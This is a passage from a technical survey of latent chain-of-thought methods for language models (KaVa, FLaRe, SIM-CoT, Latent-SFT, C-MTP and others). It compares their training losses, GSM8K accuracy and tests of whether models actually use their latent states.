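An unchanged answer after a swap doesn't prove that the latent state had no effect. Suppose that, in Mia's problem, the question adds 6 to the log-odds of "8" over "12" and the correct latent state adds another 4. The total is 10, so the model answers "8" almost every time. If a swapped state subtracts 4 instead, the total is 2, and "8" is still the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.88. Comparing the probabilities would reveal the latent state's effect. Removing the question's contribution would too, because the answer would then depend on which latent state the model received.

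LatentChem's latent states do contain information about the molecule. Lu and colleagues could predict the number of rings much better from the average of these states than from the molecule's size alone, although the model's initial representation of the molecule predicted it better still. They note that swaps can't distinguish information the model ignores from information it also has elsewhere. To rule out one other source, they gave the model the average latent states together with the molecule's representation from before the ten updates. The model scored 0.1530 on descriptions, compared with 0.1482 when it received its own latent states and the same early representation. The updates were therefore not supplying the information missing from the average states, but that information could still have come from the molecule itself, which remained in the input.

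The swaps of visual latent states in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) have the same limitation because they left the original image and question available. Testing whether latent states are sufficient on their own requires removing the other sources of information. Wei and colleagues do this by withholding the question from the answering stage while keeping the original latent states. If accuracy stays about the same, the latent states contain enough information for the reader to answer. If accuracy collapses, the latent states may lack the necessary information, or the reader may never have learned to work without the question.

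## How KaVa and FLaRe match richer targets

KaVa and FLaRe train latent states to match richer targets than the hidden state at the end of a written step. KaVa's target is a selection from the teacher's key-value cache, and FLaRe's is a compact code from which a decoder can reconstruct the whole solution. By contrast, Coconut sets no target for its latent states, and CODI compares teacher and student only after those states, at the colon before the answer.

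### KaVa's compressed cache

*KAVA* (Kuzina, Pioro and colleagues, 2025) uses one network as both teacher and student, as CODI does. The teacher reads the question, the written solution and the answer. Its cache holds a key and a value for every token of the solution, at every layer and attention head. The student produces 24 latent states instead, and training pulls their keys and values towards the teacher's.

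Later tokens access an earlier position only through its keys and values, so a cache is closer to their input than a last hidden state is. The question's keys and values are already the same in both runs. If the latent states also reproduced the teacher's whole cache for the solution, later tokens would have the same input in both runs, apart from the special tokens around the latent states.

Many solutions have more than 24 tokens, however, so the teacher's cache has to shrink first. Kuzina and colleagues adapted R-KV, a compression method for long reasoning traces, in which, according to *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), repeated checking and self-correction create redundancy. Their version gives each solution token a score:

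S = wI + (1 − w)D.

I is the token's importance, the average attention it receives from the answer's tokens. D is its distinctiveness, which is higher when its key is less similar to the other keys. The weight w is 0.1 in most runs, but D varies little between tokens, so importance can still determine which ones are kept. In Mia's problem, the answer's tokens might attend strongly to the "12" and hardly at all to the "=". KaVa keeps the 24 highest-scoring tokens separately for each layer and head, so the target for a single latent state can combine keys and values from several written tokens.

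The cache loss is

L_KV = (1/2M)(‖sg[K̃] − K‖ + ‖sg[Ṽ] − V‖),

where K̃ and Ṽ are the teacher's selected keys and values, K and V are the student's, and M is the number of latent states. The bars stand for the L1 distance or the squared error, depending on the run. The full objective is

L = −(1/N_A) log P(A | Q, Z) − (1/(N_A + N_C)) log P(C, A | Q) + α₁L_CODI + α₂L_KV.

Here Q is the question, C is the written solution, A is the answer, Z is the latent states, and N_A and N_C are the numbers of tokens in A and C. The first three terms are CODI's losses, and the last is the cache loss. Kuzina and colleagues set α₁ to 10 or 20 and α₂ to 1 or 2.

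This loss is stricter than attention requires in one respect, because it compares cache entries slot by slot even though attention doesn't depend on their order in the cache. It would penalise a student that had all the right entries in a different order.

### Accuracy compared with CODI

Kuzina and colleagues trained models on two versions of the same problems, one with solutions in bare equations and one with solutions in full sentences. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

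| Base model and solutions | Written reasoning | CODI | KaVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, equations | 50.6% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sentences | 48.5% | 20.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, equations | 61.6% | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentences | 53.2% | 49.7% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, equations | 73.2% | 61.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sentences | 68.4% | 55.9% | 60.0% |

KaVa is ahead in every row, though its lead with the 1-billion-parameter model and equations is within sampling error. Its largest leads, on Qwen, are the least reliable. With sentences, CODI scored below the 31.5% of a Qwen model that answered directly, which suggests that CODI's training went badly. Kuzina and colleagues tuned several settings for KaVa but only the learning rate for the CODI models they trained. They say that KaVa loses less accuracy than other latent methods when solutions are in sentences.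 KaVa lost less than CODI with the two smaller models, but with the largest it lost 5.7 points and CODI lost 5.1.

The ablations isolate the cache loss better. KaVa generates its latent states with PCCoT, a parallel variant of CODI that updates all the states together over a few rounds instead of producing them one by one. PCCoT trains with CODI's loss, so it is in effect KaVa without the cache loss. These results are for Llama-3.2-1B with equations:

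| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both losses | 56.5% |
| CODI's loss only (PCCoT) | 53.4% |
| Cache loss only | 52.8% |
| Both losses, no layer to transform the latent states before feeding them back | 52.2% |
| No reasoning | 30.9% |

Matching the cache at the latent states works about as well as matching hidden states after them, and combining the two adds about 3 points. Kuzina and colleagues also argue that the cache loss makes up for a poor target at the colon. When they kept the last written step in the teacher's text, KaVa fell 5.3 points to 51.2% and PCCoT fell 6.2 points to 47.2%. But the two drops are close, and PCCoT's score had a standard error of 2.9 points, so the cache loss may not have protected KaVa at all.

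Solutions written as equations often need no compression. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* reports that their median length is 21 tokens, which fits into 24 latent states. When Kuzina and colleagues decoded KaVa's latent states for a problem about two televisions at 650 dollars each, the first seven decoded to "650*2=1300" and the marker that ends an equation. KaVa had learned something close to a parallel copy of the written step. For solutions written as sentences, the decoded tokens were mostly uninformative, perhaps because each target mixed several written tokens.

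### What a compressed cache loses

A student that perfectly matches a compressed cache will behave like a teacher reading that cache, which differs slightly from the original teacher. Suppose the attention weights at the colon, before softmax normalisation, total 6 for the solution and 2 for everything else, so the solution gets 75% of the attention. If the selected tokens account for 5 of the 6, their share is 5/7, or 71%, and the output hardly changes, but if they account for only 2, the share falls to 50%. KaVa takes the reader of the cache into account by selecting tokens by their importance to the answer, which limits this error. However, its settings for the largest model with sentences give importance a weight of zero.

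Kuzina and colleagues say the original model can still use the compressed cache, but they don't report how accurately it answers with one. Studies of compression during ordinary reasoning suggest caution. *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) found that applying R-KV at a compression rate of 25% made two models' solutions to MATH-500 problems 39% and 79% longer on average. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) found that models with compressed caches could remain competitively accurate on competition mathematics and science questions while their reasoning became substantially less valid or less faithful. Compression should do less harm in KaVa, which compresses a finished solution and needs only a short answer from it. But KaVa's importance score counts only attention from the answer, so it would not protect information needed for a later explanation.

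A functional loss can train a compressed cache directly. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) describes methods that minimise the KL divergence between a model's output with the full context and its output with a compressed one. *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation* adds latent embeddings to the cache and trains them on a frozen model's next-token loss. Neither approach requires a compressed entry to resemble any entry in the original cache. Kuzina and colleagues did not compare KaVa with such a loss.

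### FLaRe's latent space

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* introduces FLaRe (Flow-based Latent Reasoning). FLaRe first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder takes a solution written as equations and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in eight latent states of 512 numbers each. The decoder learns to reconstruct the solution from latent states sampled from this distribution. A second model, which receives only the question, then learns to generate such latent states and to answer from them.

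Its developers measured direct accuracy on the answer that the second model gives after producing its latent states. They measured decoded accuracy on the answer in the solution that the decoder writes from the same states, without access to the question.

Making the code more faithful did not make it a better target. With 32 latent states instead of eight, the share of solutions that the decoder restored exactly rose from 96.8% to 99.4%, but direct accuracy fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. Across 66 autoencoders, the correlation between exact restoration and decoded accuracy was −0.12. The developers attribute this to the second model having to generate every extra detail in the code from the question alone. They got better results by corrupting the autoencoder's inputs and codes during training, so that nearby codes decode to the same solution and a generated code only has to be in the right region.

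### Flow matching

The second model generates codes by flow matching, which turns random noise into data in small steps. In training, the model sees a point on the straight line between a noise vector ε and a real code c,

zₜ = (1 − t)ε + tc,

and predicts the direction of travel, c − ε, under a squared-error loss. The time t runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, the finished code. To reason about a new question, the model starts from fresh noise and takes 20 small steps in the directions it predicts.

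This loss is still a squared error, so the model predicts an average at every step. It doesn't end at an average of the valid solutions because the later predictions average over fewer and fewer candidates. In the earlier example, with two equally common targets of 1 and −1, the best single prediction was 0. At t = 0, the flow model's best prediction also leads to 0, because noise contains no information about which code it belongs to. But if the point is at 0.5 when t = 0.5, the code is 1 with probability 0.88, so the best estimate of the endpoint is 0.76. As t grows, the estimates get closer to 1 or −1, and a run that starts from positive noise ends at 1, while one that starts from negative noise ends at −1.

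A single large step would therefore give the average. FLaRe's sampler amplifies the question's influence at each step, so its one-step result isn't exactly an average, but it is still a rough first estimate. After its first stage of training, FLaRe had a decoded accuracy of 40.6% with one step and 61.3% with twenty, so the extra steps produce better solutions. However, direct accuracy was 55.3% in both cases, so the model's actual answers depend very little on turning the estimate into one particular solution.

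The clearer benefit of learning a distribution is variety. With 16 noise samples per question, FLaRe produced at least one correct solution for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single sample. Adding noise to the latent states of Coconut, CODI or PCCoT raised this figure by at most 5 points. But FLaRe's samples gave an average of 3.4 different answers per question, of which at most one can be right, so much of the variety consists of mistakes.

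### Several solutions to the same question

Two sets of experiments tested whether latent reasoning benefits from training on more than one solution per question. One FLaRe experiment added 216,000 alternative solutions to a training set that had mostly one per question. Direct accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.0% and decoded accuracy from 56.7% to 59.7%. Adding a similar number of solutions to new questions in the same style left direct accuracy unchanged and raised decoded accuracy only to 58.5%. This suggests that the alternative solutions did more than enlarge the dataset, although the gains are small.

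*Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning* reports a similar test of earlier methods, using 100,000 GSM8K-style questions with two to five solutions each. A second task was to multiply three matrices, which a model can do by starting with either the first or the last pair. The training program picked one solution per question at random in each epoch. "Distill" uses the same kind of loss as CODI but has no latent states. The results are for Llama-3.2-1B.

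| Training solutions | Written reasoning | CODI | Coconut | Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one per question | 36.2% | 24.8% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| GSM8K, two to five | 40.3% | 24.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| Matrices, one order | 97.2% | 23.5% | 5.7% | 21.8% |
| Matrices, two orders | 95.6% | 18.9% | 5.1% | 27.7% |

On GSM8K, written reasoning gained 4 points from the extra solutions, and none of the other methods gained anything. According to the paper, CODI's student must match different teacher states for the same question and so learns their average. That could explain CODI's loss on the matrices, but it doesn't fit the results for Distill and Coconut. Distill should average in the same way but gained 6 points on the matrices, and Coconut did no better with several solutions even though it has no teacher states to average. The paper also points out that these methods follow a single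 deterministic path for each question, which is true of Coconut too.

The results are consistent with an advantage for flow matching, but the two papers used different data and amounts of training. A direct test would train a model on the same solutions to predict FLaRe's codes with ordinary squared error, but the developers did not report one.

### Training the reader on imperfect states

FLaRe's answers improved more when its developers changed the codes they trained the reader on. In the basic version, the model learned to answer from exact codes produced by the encoder, and its direct accuracy was 45.7%. When half of the codes were the model's own rough predictions and the rest had added noise, direct accuracy rose to 53.3%, while decoded accuracy stayed at 57%. The model had become better at using its latent states, although the solutions they encoded were no more accurate.

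A second stage of training uses 100,000 new questions with answers but no solutions. The model generates eight sets of latent states per question, the decoder turns them into text, and the solutions that reach the right answer become new targets. A functional loss on the final answer also sends gradients back through every step from noise to code. This stage raised direct accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1%. The functional loss was responsible for nearly all of the gain, since accuracy was 55.1% without it and 59.0% without the flow loss on the new targets.

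This extra training also complicates the comparison with KaVa. The finished FLaRe scored 59.1% with Llama-3.2-1B and 65.2% with the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with KaVa's 56.5% and 65.7%. Before the second stage, FLaRe scored lower than KaVa at both sizes, even though it had already trained on more solutions.

### The twin test

Accuracy can't show whether the answer comes from the latent states, so FLaRe uses a test with a predictable outcome. The test changes one number in a question to make a "twin" with a different answer, runs the model on the twin and inserts the resulting latent states into the original question. In Mia's case, an answer of 5 to the 4-notebook question would mean the model had followed the 5-notebook latent states. The test used 824 pairs and models based on Llama-3.2-1B. The last column covers only pairs in which the model normally solves both questions.

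| Model | Original answer | Neither | Twin's answer | Twin's answer, both solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.2% | 2.5% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 8.7% | 51.6% | 39.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 15.0% | 47.7% | 37.3% | 76.1% |
| CODI | 19.8% | 48.4% | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 20.8% | 51.6% | 27.7% | 62.3% |
| Coconut | 29.5% | 63.2% | 7.3% | 19.2% |

The results for all pairs understate how much the latent models use their states. The written-reasoning model received correct steps for the twin, whereas the latent models received what they had computed themselves, which was often wrong. In at least 96% of the cases where FLaRe gave neither answer, it also failed the twin under normal conditions. The last column gives a fairer comparison, although each model's score covers a different set of pairs.

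A first-stage FLaRe model nearly always answers according to a correct latent state, even when the question contradicts that state. This is strong evidence that the answer depends on the state's content, because merely disrupting the state would not produce the twin's answer. CODI also gives the twin's answer in two-thirds of the pairs it can solve, a far larger effect than Chang and colleagues found when they swapped latent states in larger models.

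FLaRe's decoded solutions also matched its answers better than the readings from other models matched theirs. When the edit changed an intermediate result, the decoder recovered the twin's values from FLaRe's latent states in 81% of pairs, and in about half of those FLaRe also gave the twin's answer. Coconut's latent states showed the twin's values in 45% of pairs, but it also gave the twin's answer in only 6% of pairs. FLaRe had the advantage of a decoder trained for this purpose, while the developers read the other models' states through the output layer.

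They also measured FLaRe's accuracy on GSM8K with its latent states replaced or removed.

| Latent states | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| Zeroed | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| Removed | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| From another question | 5.9% | 21.6% |

Zeroing is a milder intervention here than in SWITCH or the chess model because FLaRe rescales its codes to have a mean of zero, which makes a zeroed state the average state. The first-stage model still solved 47.4% of the problems with zeroed states. The right content added only 8 points to that, but accuracy collapsed when the content was wrong, so a reader can rely heavily on latent states without needing them for most of the problems it solves.

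The second stage made FLaRe more accurate but less dependent on its latent states. It gave the twin's answer less often and the original answer more often, and it was less affected by states from another question. Because the question remains visible throughout, the answer loss doesn't prevent the model from partly bypassing its latent states.

FLaRe is good evidence that a reader can learn to use latent states trained towards a feature target. It doesn't show that resemblance to the target was enough, because the developers never removed the answer loss from the first stage, and changing how they trained the reader made a large difference. The case for KaVa rests on accuracy. Kuzina and colleagues compared the student's cache with the teacher's on an example problem and found the expected similarities, but they did not swap or zero the latent states, and the twin test did not include KaVa.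 The cache loss clearly helps the model answer correctly, but part of that gain might come from improving the shared network rather than from what the latent states contain.

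## How latent states are trained on the text they replace or precede

KaVa and FLaRe first compress a written solution, then train latent states to match the compressed version. Other methods keep the solution as text and train each latent state to yield either the step it replaces or the text that follows. In Mia's problem, a state that replaces "4 × 3 = 12" would have to yield either that equation or the next one, "20 − 12 = 8".

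### Why the answer alone is a weak signal

In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong without such text by training GPT-2 on GSM8K-style problems with a loss on the final answer only. The models with latent states did no better than one that answered directly. They identify two failure modes. In gradient attenuation, most of the training signal reaches only the first latent state. In representational drift, the latent states move away from the region that the embeddings of written reasoning occupy. The weak gradients may be a result of the failure as well as a cause, because a latent state that the model bypasses gets almost no gradient.

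Chen, Leong and colleagues sort supervision methods by which text they use. Trajectory supervision trains latent states to predict the reasoning that comes next, as Coconut's training stages do. Space supervision ties each state to the step it replaces, by having a decoder reconstruct the step's text or by reducing the distance between the state and an encoding of the step. They report that the distance loss often reduced how much information the latent states could hold, while reconstruction preserved that capacity. To compare models, they froze the latent states and trained a shared decoder to recover the written steps from them. Models whose steps were easier to recover were also more accurate, though better training could have caused both.

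### SIM-CoT and the replaced step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, introduced a decoder of this kind to prevent a collapse they had seen in Coconut. With two latent states per step, accuracy generally improved from one latent step to four, but with five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The average distance between latent states was 28.34 in a normal five-step model and 4.21 in a failed one. The failed model's states decoded mostly to numbers and had almost completely lost the operators, without which, for example, a state that encodes 4 and 3 can't determine whether the next number is 12 or 7.

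SIM-CoT adds a second language model during training. For each step k, this decoder receives the latent state zₖ, but not the question or the other states, and learns to write the step. The loss is

L = λ_step L_step + λ_lm L_answer, with L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖₜ | zₖ, yₖ,<ₜ),

where yₖₜ is token t of step k and yₖ,<ₜ are the tokens before it. Gradients pass through the decoder into the latent states and the main model. Because different states have to produce different steps, they can't all become alike. The developers discard the decoder after training, so it adds nothing to the cost of using the model.

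| Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut with SIM-CoT | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.4% | 33.2% | 42.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.5% | not reported | not reported | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7% | not reported | not reported | 61.1% | 64.1% |

These GSM8K results show large gains for Coconut and smaller ones for CODI, which already learns from a teacher. The SIM-CoT paper reports the gain over CODI on GPT-2 as 4.3 points in its introduction but 0.6 in its results table. Gains over CODI were also inconsistent in later tests. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, retrained SIM-CoT and CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. SIM-CoT scored 0.9 points above CODI when the solutions were equations and 3.5 points below it when they were sentences. Cui,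 Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found SIM-CoT 1.4 points below CODI on GPT-2 and 0.5 above it on Llama.

Cui and colleagues also raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 34.1% to 41.1% without a decoder, by mixing examples from earlier training stages into later ones. Simpler methods may therefore provide part of SIM-CoT's benefit to Coconut.

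Withholding the question from the decoder makes reconstruction a fairly strict test of what a latent state contains. But even a perfect reconstruction of "4 × 3 = 12" doesn't show that the state contains the 12. The decoder writes "4 × 3 =" first and can then do the multiplication itself, so the state may hold only the two factors and the operator. In that case, the main model would still have to multiply them.

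The main model may also bypass the step altogether, because L_step doesn't depend on how the main model reads the state. This seems to happen on ProsQA. When Cui and colleagues swamped the latent states of a SIM-CoT model with random noise, its accuracy fell only from 100% to 97.6%, even though training had required each state to encode its step.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of decoder. With Llama-3.2-1B as the main model, a same-size decoder raised CODI's accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but 3B and 8B decoders lowered it to about 50%. Wei, Liu and colleagues suggest that the smaller decoder works better because it starts as a copy of the main model and encodes information compatibly. If so, SIM-CoT relies on the decoder and the main model using latent states in similar ways, which its loss doesn't require.

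### Latent-SFT and its two masks

Latent-SFT, which Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, builds latent states from the text they replace and judges them by the text that follows. An encoder reads the question and the written solution, which the developers cut into short segments, usually of two or four tokens, with a placeholder after each. The output layer converts the hidden state at placeholder i into a probability αᵢᵥ for every vocabulary entry v. The latent state is the average of the token embeddings eᵥ, weighted by these probabilities:

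zᵢ = Σᵥ αᵢᵥeᵥ.

Two attention masks determine what each part of the model can attend to. The induction mask lets a placeholder attend only to the written text before it, so each latent state has to summarise the solution so far without relying on the other latent states. When a decoder writes the rest of the solution and the answer, the supervision mask hides the segments that the latent states have replaced and any later latent states. If each segment were a whole step, the decoder would have to write "20 − 12 = 8" from Mia's question and z₁. Without the mask, it could copy the 12 from the text. But the question stays visible, so the decoder can still repeat the multiplication instead of using z₁.

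This resembles Coconut's loss on the remaining text, but Latent-SFT applies it after every segment. In a second phase, the model has to produce the latent states itself, without access to the written solution. Its loss adds the cross-entropy on the answer to

KL(αᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

averaged over the latent positions, where qᵢ is the model's own next-token distribution. This looks like a functional loss because it compares probabilities. But these probabilities are the weights that define the latent state, so if they match, the two states are identical. Latent-SFT therefore uses a functional criterion to construct its targets and a representational one to learn them.

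Like squared error, the KL loss trains the model to average the latent states of equally likely solutions. Deng and colleagues see these mixtures as an advantage because one state can represent several solutions, but each training sequence contains latent states built from just one solution. They add random noise to the target weights at every training step so that the model doesn't fit the encoder's output too exactly.

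The ablations give accuracy on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B:

| Variant | Two tokens per latent state | Four tokens per latent state |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| No noise in the KL targets | 50.4% | 44.6% |
| No supervision mask | 49.0% | 42.6% |
| No induction mask | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| Hidden states instead of mixed embeddings | 41.1% | 36.7% |

The supervision mask, which makes the decoder work without the replaced text, adds 3 to 4 points. The way the encoder builds the latent states and the form they take matter more. None of the variants removes the KL term, so these results don't show how much the model gains from matching the encoder's latent states.

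Deng and colleagues report that Latent-SFT outperforms written reasoning, which scored 49.4%, but the comparison seems uneven. With two tokens per state, Latent-SFT used an average of 12.8 latent states, about half the number of tokens in a solution written in equations. The written solutions averaged 70 tokens, the usual length of solutions in sentences. When Yerram and colleagues trained the same base model to reason in writing, it scored 61.9% with equations and 53.7% with sentences.

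On the AIME 2024 competition, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.2% with Latent-SFT and 17.7% with written reasoning. Deng and colleagues limited both to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The written solutions averaged 4,016, so the limit probably cut many of them off.

### Training on what comes next

*Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only some of the text. It trains a compressor to turn a short span of tokens into one latent vector, which the model reads instead of the span. At the latent position, the model has to predict the first token after the span. If the span is "4 × 3 =", the target is "12". Later tokens can attend to the latent vector, so their losses also help to train it. This training preserves information that helps the model to continue the text and doesn't constrain what else the vector contains. If the next words are easy to predict without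 the span, the loss barely constrains the vector.

When the model is in use, there is no finished text to compress, so a small decoder drafts up to five tokens and a gate determines how many are reliable enough to pass to the compressor. Removing this gate reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, from 29.7% to 1.7%.

Xie and colleagues also compared two fixed rules for choosing what to compress. Qwen3-4B solved 54.7% of GSM-Hard with full written reasoning, 17.3% when the compressor replaced random spans of two to five tokens, and 51.8% when it left all numbers as text. They conclude that the choice of spans is decisive. However, part of the difference comes from compressing less, since the reasoning on GSM-Hard kept about 80% of its length when numbers stayed as text and roughly 30% with random spans. On MultiArith, which has simpler problems, random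 compression lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points. Large numbers are probably hard to recover from a single vector, even when the loss trains the model to recover them.

*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (ALAR) applies the same idea to agents that search for information or call software tools over several turns. Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, collected successful runs from a teacher that reasons in writing before each action, then replaced each passage of reasoning with four latent states. The student's loss is

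−Σₜ [log π(mₜ | sₜ) + log π(aₜ | sₜ, mₜ, zₜ)],

where sₜ is the context at turn t, mₜ is the token that starts latent reasoning, zₜ is the group of latent states and aₜ is the teacher's action. The latent states have no target of their own. If two lines of reasoning lead to the same search query, the loss doesn't distinguish between them at that turn. ALAR's criterion is thus about as loose as that of Coconut's last stage, but a run with several actions provides more training signal than a single answer.

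After this training, the agents used latent reasoning on every turn. On six sets of search questions, a 7-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy fell from 42.7% to 40.5%, but it generated 112 tokens instead of 236. A 4-billion-parameter agent's tool-calling score rose from 86.1% to 88.8%, and it used 87 tokens instead of 760. Reinforcement learning then trained the agents to choose between latent and written reasoning at each turn, which raised the search agent's accuracy to 41.7% and the tool-calling agent's score to 89.2%.

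It is unclear how much the latent states contribute. With one per turn instead of four, the final agents still scored 40.6% on search and 87.4% on tool calls. Jung and colleagues compared one to eight latent states but did not test zero, and training on successful actions might have improved the tool-calling model by itself. They argue that many turns need little reasoning because the next action depends mainly on what the last one returned. A model could most easily bypass its latent states on those turns.

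### Weak and strong supervision

Cui and colleagues tested whether closer supervision prevents such shortcuts. They class SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised, and Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised because their losses constrain the latent states only through later effects. CoLaR trains each latent state to match the combined embeddings of several consecutive solution tokens (five in this study). To test how much the models rely on the latent states, they added random noise to them that was about a hundred times as long as the original vectors. For written reasoning, they added the noise to the last reasoning token before the answer. The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.2-1B.

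| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |

The weakly supervised methods kept about half of their accuracy on GSM8K, compared with less than a fifth for the strongly supervised ones. On ProsQA, only CoLaR lost much. Removing the latent states had similar effects. CODI still solved around 30% of GSM8K, and CoLaR solved almost none. But the pattern on GSM8K didn't hold for GPT-2, where Coconut kept 11% of its accuracy and the other three methods kept 15% to 20%.

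If accuracy stays high under the noise, that is good evidence of a shortcut. A large drop is harder to interpret, because noise of this size can disrupt the model whatever the latent states contain. Accuracy with written reasoning fell to 0.4% on ProsQA, where guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. The drops therefore show that the model depends on the interface, but don't establish that it uses the content.

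Cui and colleagues also examined whether latent states keep several hypotheses open. They ran their improved Coconut model on GPT-2 for some latent steps, then sampled 100 written continuations. The model produced an average of 18.8 different next steps after one latent step, compared with 3.7 after one written step. The number rose to 20.4 after two latent steps and fell to 15.8 after five. It should have kept growing if the model were doing a breadth-first search, which keeps every partial solution open. Cui and colleagues infer that the model drops some possibilities.

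More variety did not make the model's most common answer more accurate. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 samples was correct for 82% of problems, compared with 62% after a written step, but the most common answer was correct for 44% of problems in both cases. After five steps, the most common answer was correct for 39% of problems with latent steps and 44% with written ones. The samples after one latent step contained 28 different final answers on average, so much of the variety probably reflects uncertainty rather than different valid solutions.

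Deng and colleagues make a stronger claim for Latent-SFT, that by their measure its latent states support three to four solutions at once. A solution gets credit when its tokens are among the 100 most likely at the corresponding latent state. Different solutions to the same problem often share numbers and operators, so several can get credit even when the state encodes only one.

From both sets of tests, Cui and colleagues conclude that strong supervision involves a trade-off, reducing shortcuts but leaving room for fewer hypotheses. The evidence that it leaves room for fewer hypotheses is thin. When they sampled 100 final answers per problem on GPT-2, they got an average of 15.8 different answers from the improved Coconut, 13.6 from SIM-CoT, 13.0 from CODI and 3.2 from CoLaR. On Llama, CoLaR's average was 7.6, higher than CODI's 6.4. SIM-CoT also gave more varied answers than CODI on both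 models, despite its stronger supervision. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes largely from CoLaR on GPT-2, which solved only 18% of the problems.

### Direct and indirect supervision

Yerram and colleagues divide the methods differently. They call supervision direct if the written solution determines what each latent state is, as in CoLaR, and indirect if the latent state is the model's own hidden state and the solution affects it only through a loss. This makes SIM-CoT an indirect method, although Cui and colleagues count it as strongly supervised. Direct methods can train on all the latent states in one pass because the states are known in advance, while indirect methods have to generate them one after another.

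Yerram and colleagues also introduced a direct method, C-MTP. Each latent state is the average embedding of a few consecutive solution tokens, and the model learns to predict those tokens from the question and the earlier latent states. When answering a new question, it samples the tokens and averages their embeddings. An average loses word order, so "20 − 12" and "12 − 20" would give the same state, but this turned out to matter little. When the researchers supplied the averages for a complete correct solution written in sentences, the model's accuracy was about 95% with two tokens per state and 88% with four. This is an easy test because a complete solution contains the answer, but it shows that the model can extract the necessary information from such averages. Most of C-MTP's mistakes come from predicting the wrong tokens, especially in calculations.

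The table compares the methods on Llama-3.2-1B. C-MTP uses two tokens per state. CODI uses six latent states in the first two rows and ten, its best setting, in the other rows.

| Problems and solutions | Average length of written reasoning | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, equations | 27 tokens | 61.9% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| GSM8K, sentences | 70 tokens | 53.7% | 47.8% | 44.4% | 43.5% |
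| GSM8K, solutions by a language model | 174 tokens | 44.0% | 28.4% | not reported | 35.2% |
| MATH, solutions by a language model | 350 tokens | 23.8% | 9.9% | not reported | 7.4% |

In its ICML 2026 abstract, *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* recommends direct supervision for compact solutions and finds that indirect supervision works better for verbose ones. One proposed reason is that CODI's six latent states have no room for filler, whereas C-MTP must predict every word. But C-MTP was ahead on the 174-token solutions, so verbosity alone doesn't determine which method does better. Both methods fell much further behind written reasoning as solutions grew longer, which suggests that the usual tests on equations overstate how well latent reasoning works.

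Yerram and colleagues found that more than half of the usual GSM8K-style training examples share 100 underlying structures, so a model can learn a separate shortcut for each common type of problem. To see how well the methods handle unfamiliar problems, they withheld some structures from training and tested the models on them. C-MTP scored 42.9% on three-step problems and 24.0% on four-step problems, compared with 27.1% and 13.8% for CODI. Predicting the solution's tokens seems to help a model generalize to new structures, although C-MTP also used CODI's distillation loss and differs from CODI in how it generates latent states.

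## How better feature alignment came with worse accuracy in five visual models

The latent states discussed so far mostly replace text. In a vision-language model, they can also replace a second look at part of the image, in which case they are trained to match that part's features. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five models this way in *Cosine Misleads*. The two models whose latent states matched these features best were the least accurate, by a wide margin on one test.

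### Latent visual reasoning

A vision-language model divides an image into patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a vector that the language model can read alongside the words of the question. Suppose the question asks for the colour of a cyclist's helmet in a photo of a busy street, and only a few patches show the helmet. *Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced LVR, a method that trains the model to reproduce the vectors of those patches before it answers.

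The training data, Visual-CoT, contains 438,000 questions with answers, each with a box marking the relevant part of the image. The model reads the image, the question and a special token, followed by the vectors of the patches inside the box. At each step, its last hidden state has to predict the next patch vector. The loss is

L = L_text + λ(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − vₜ‖²,

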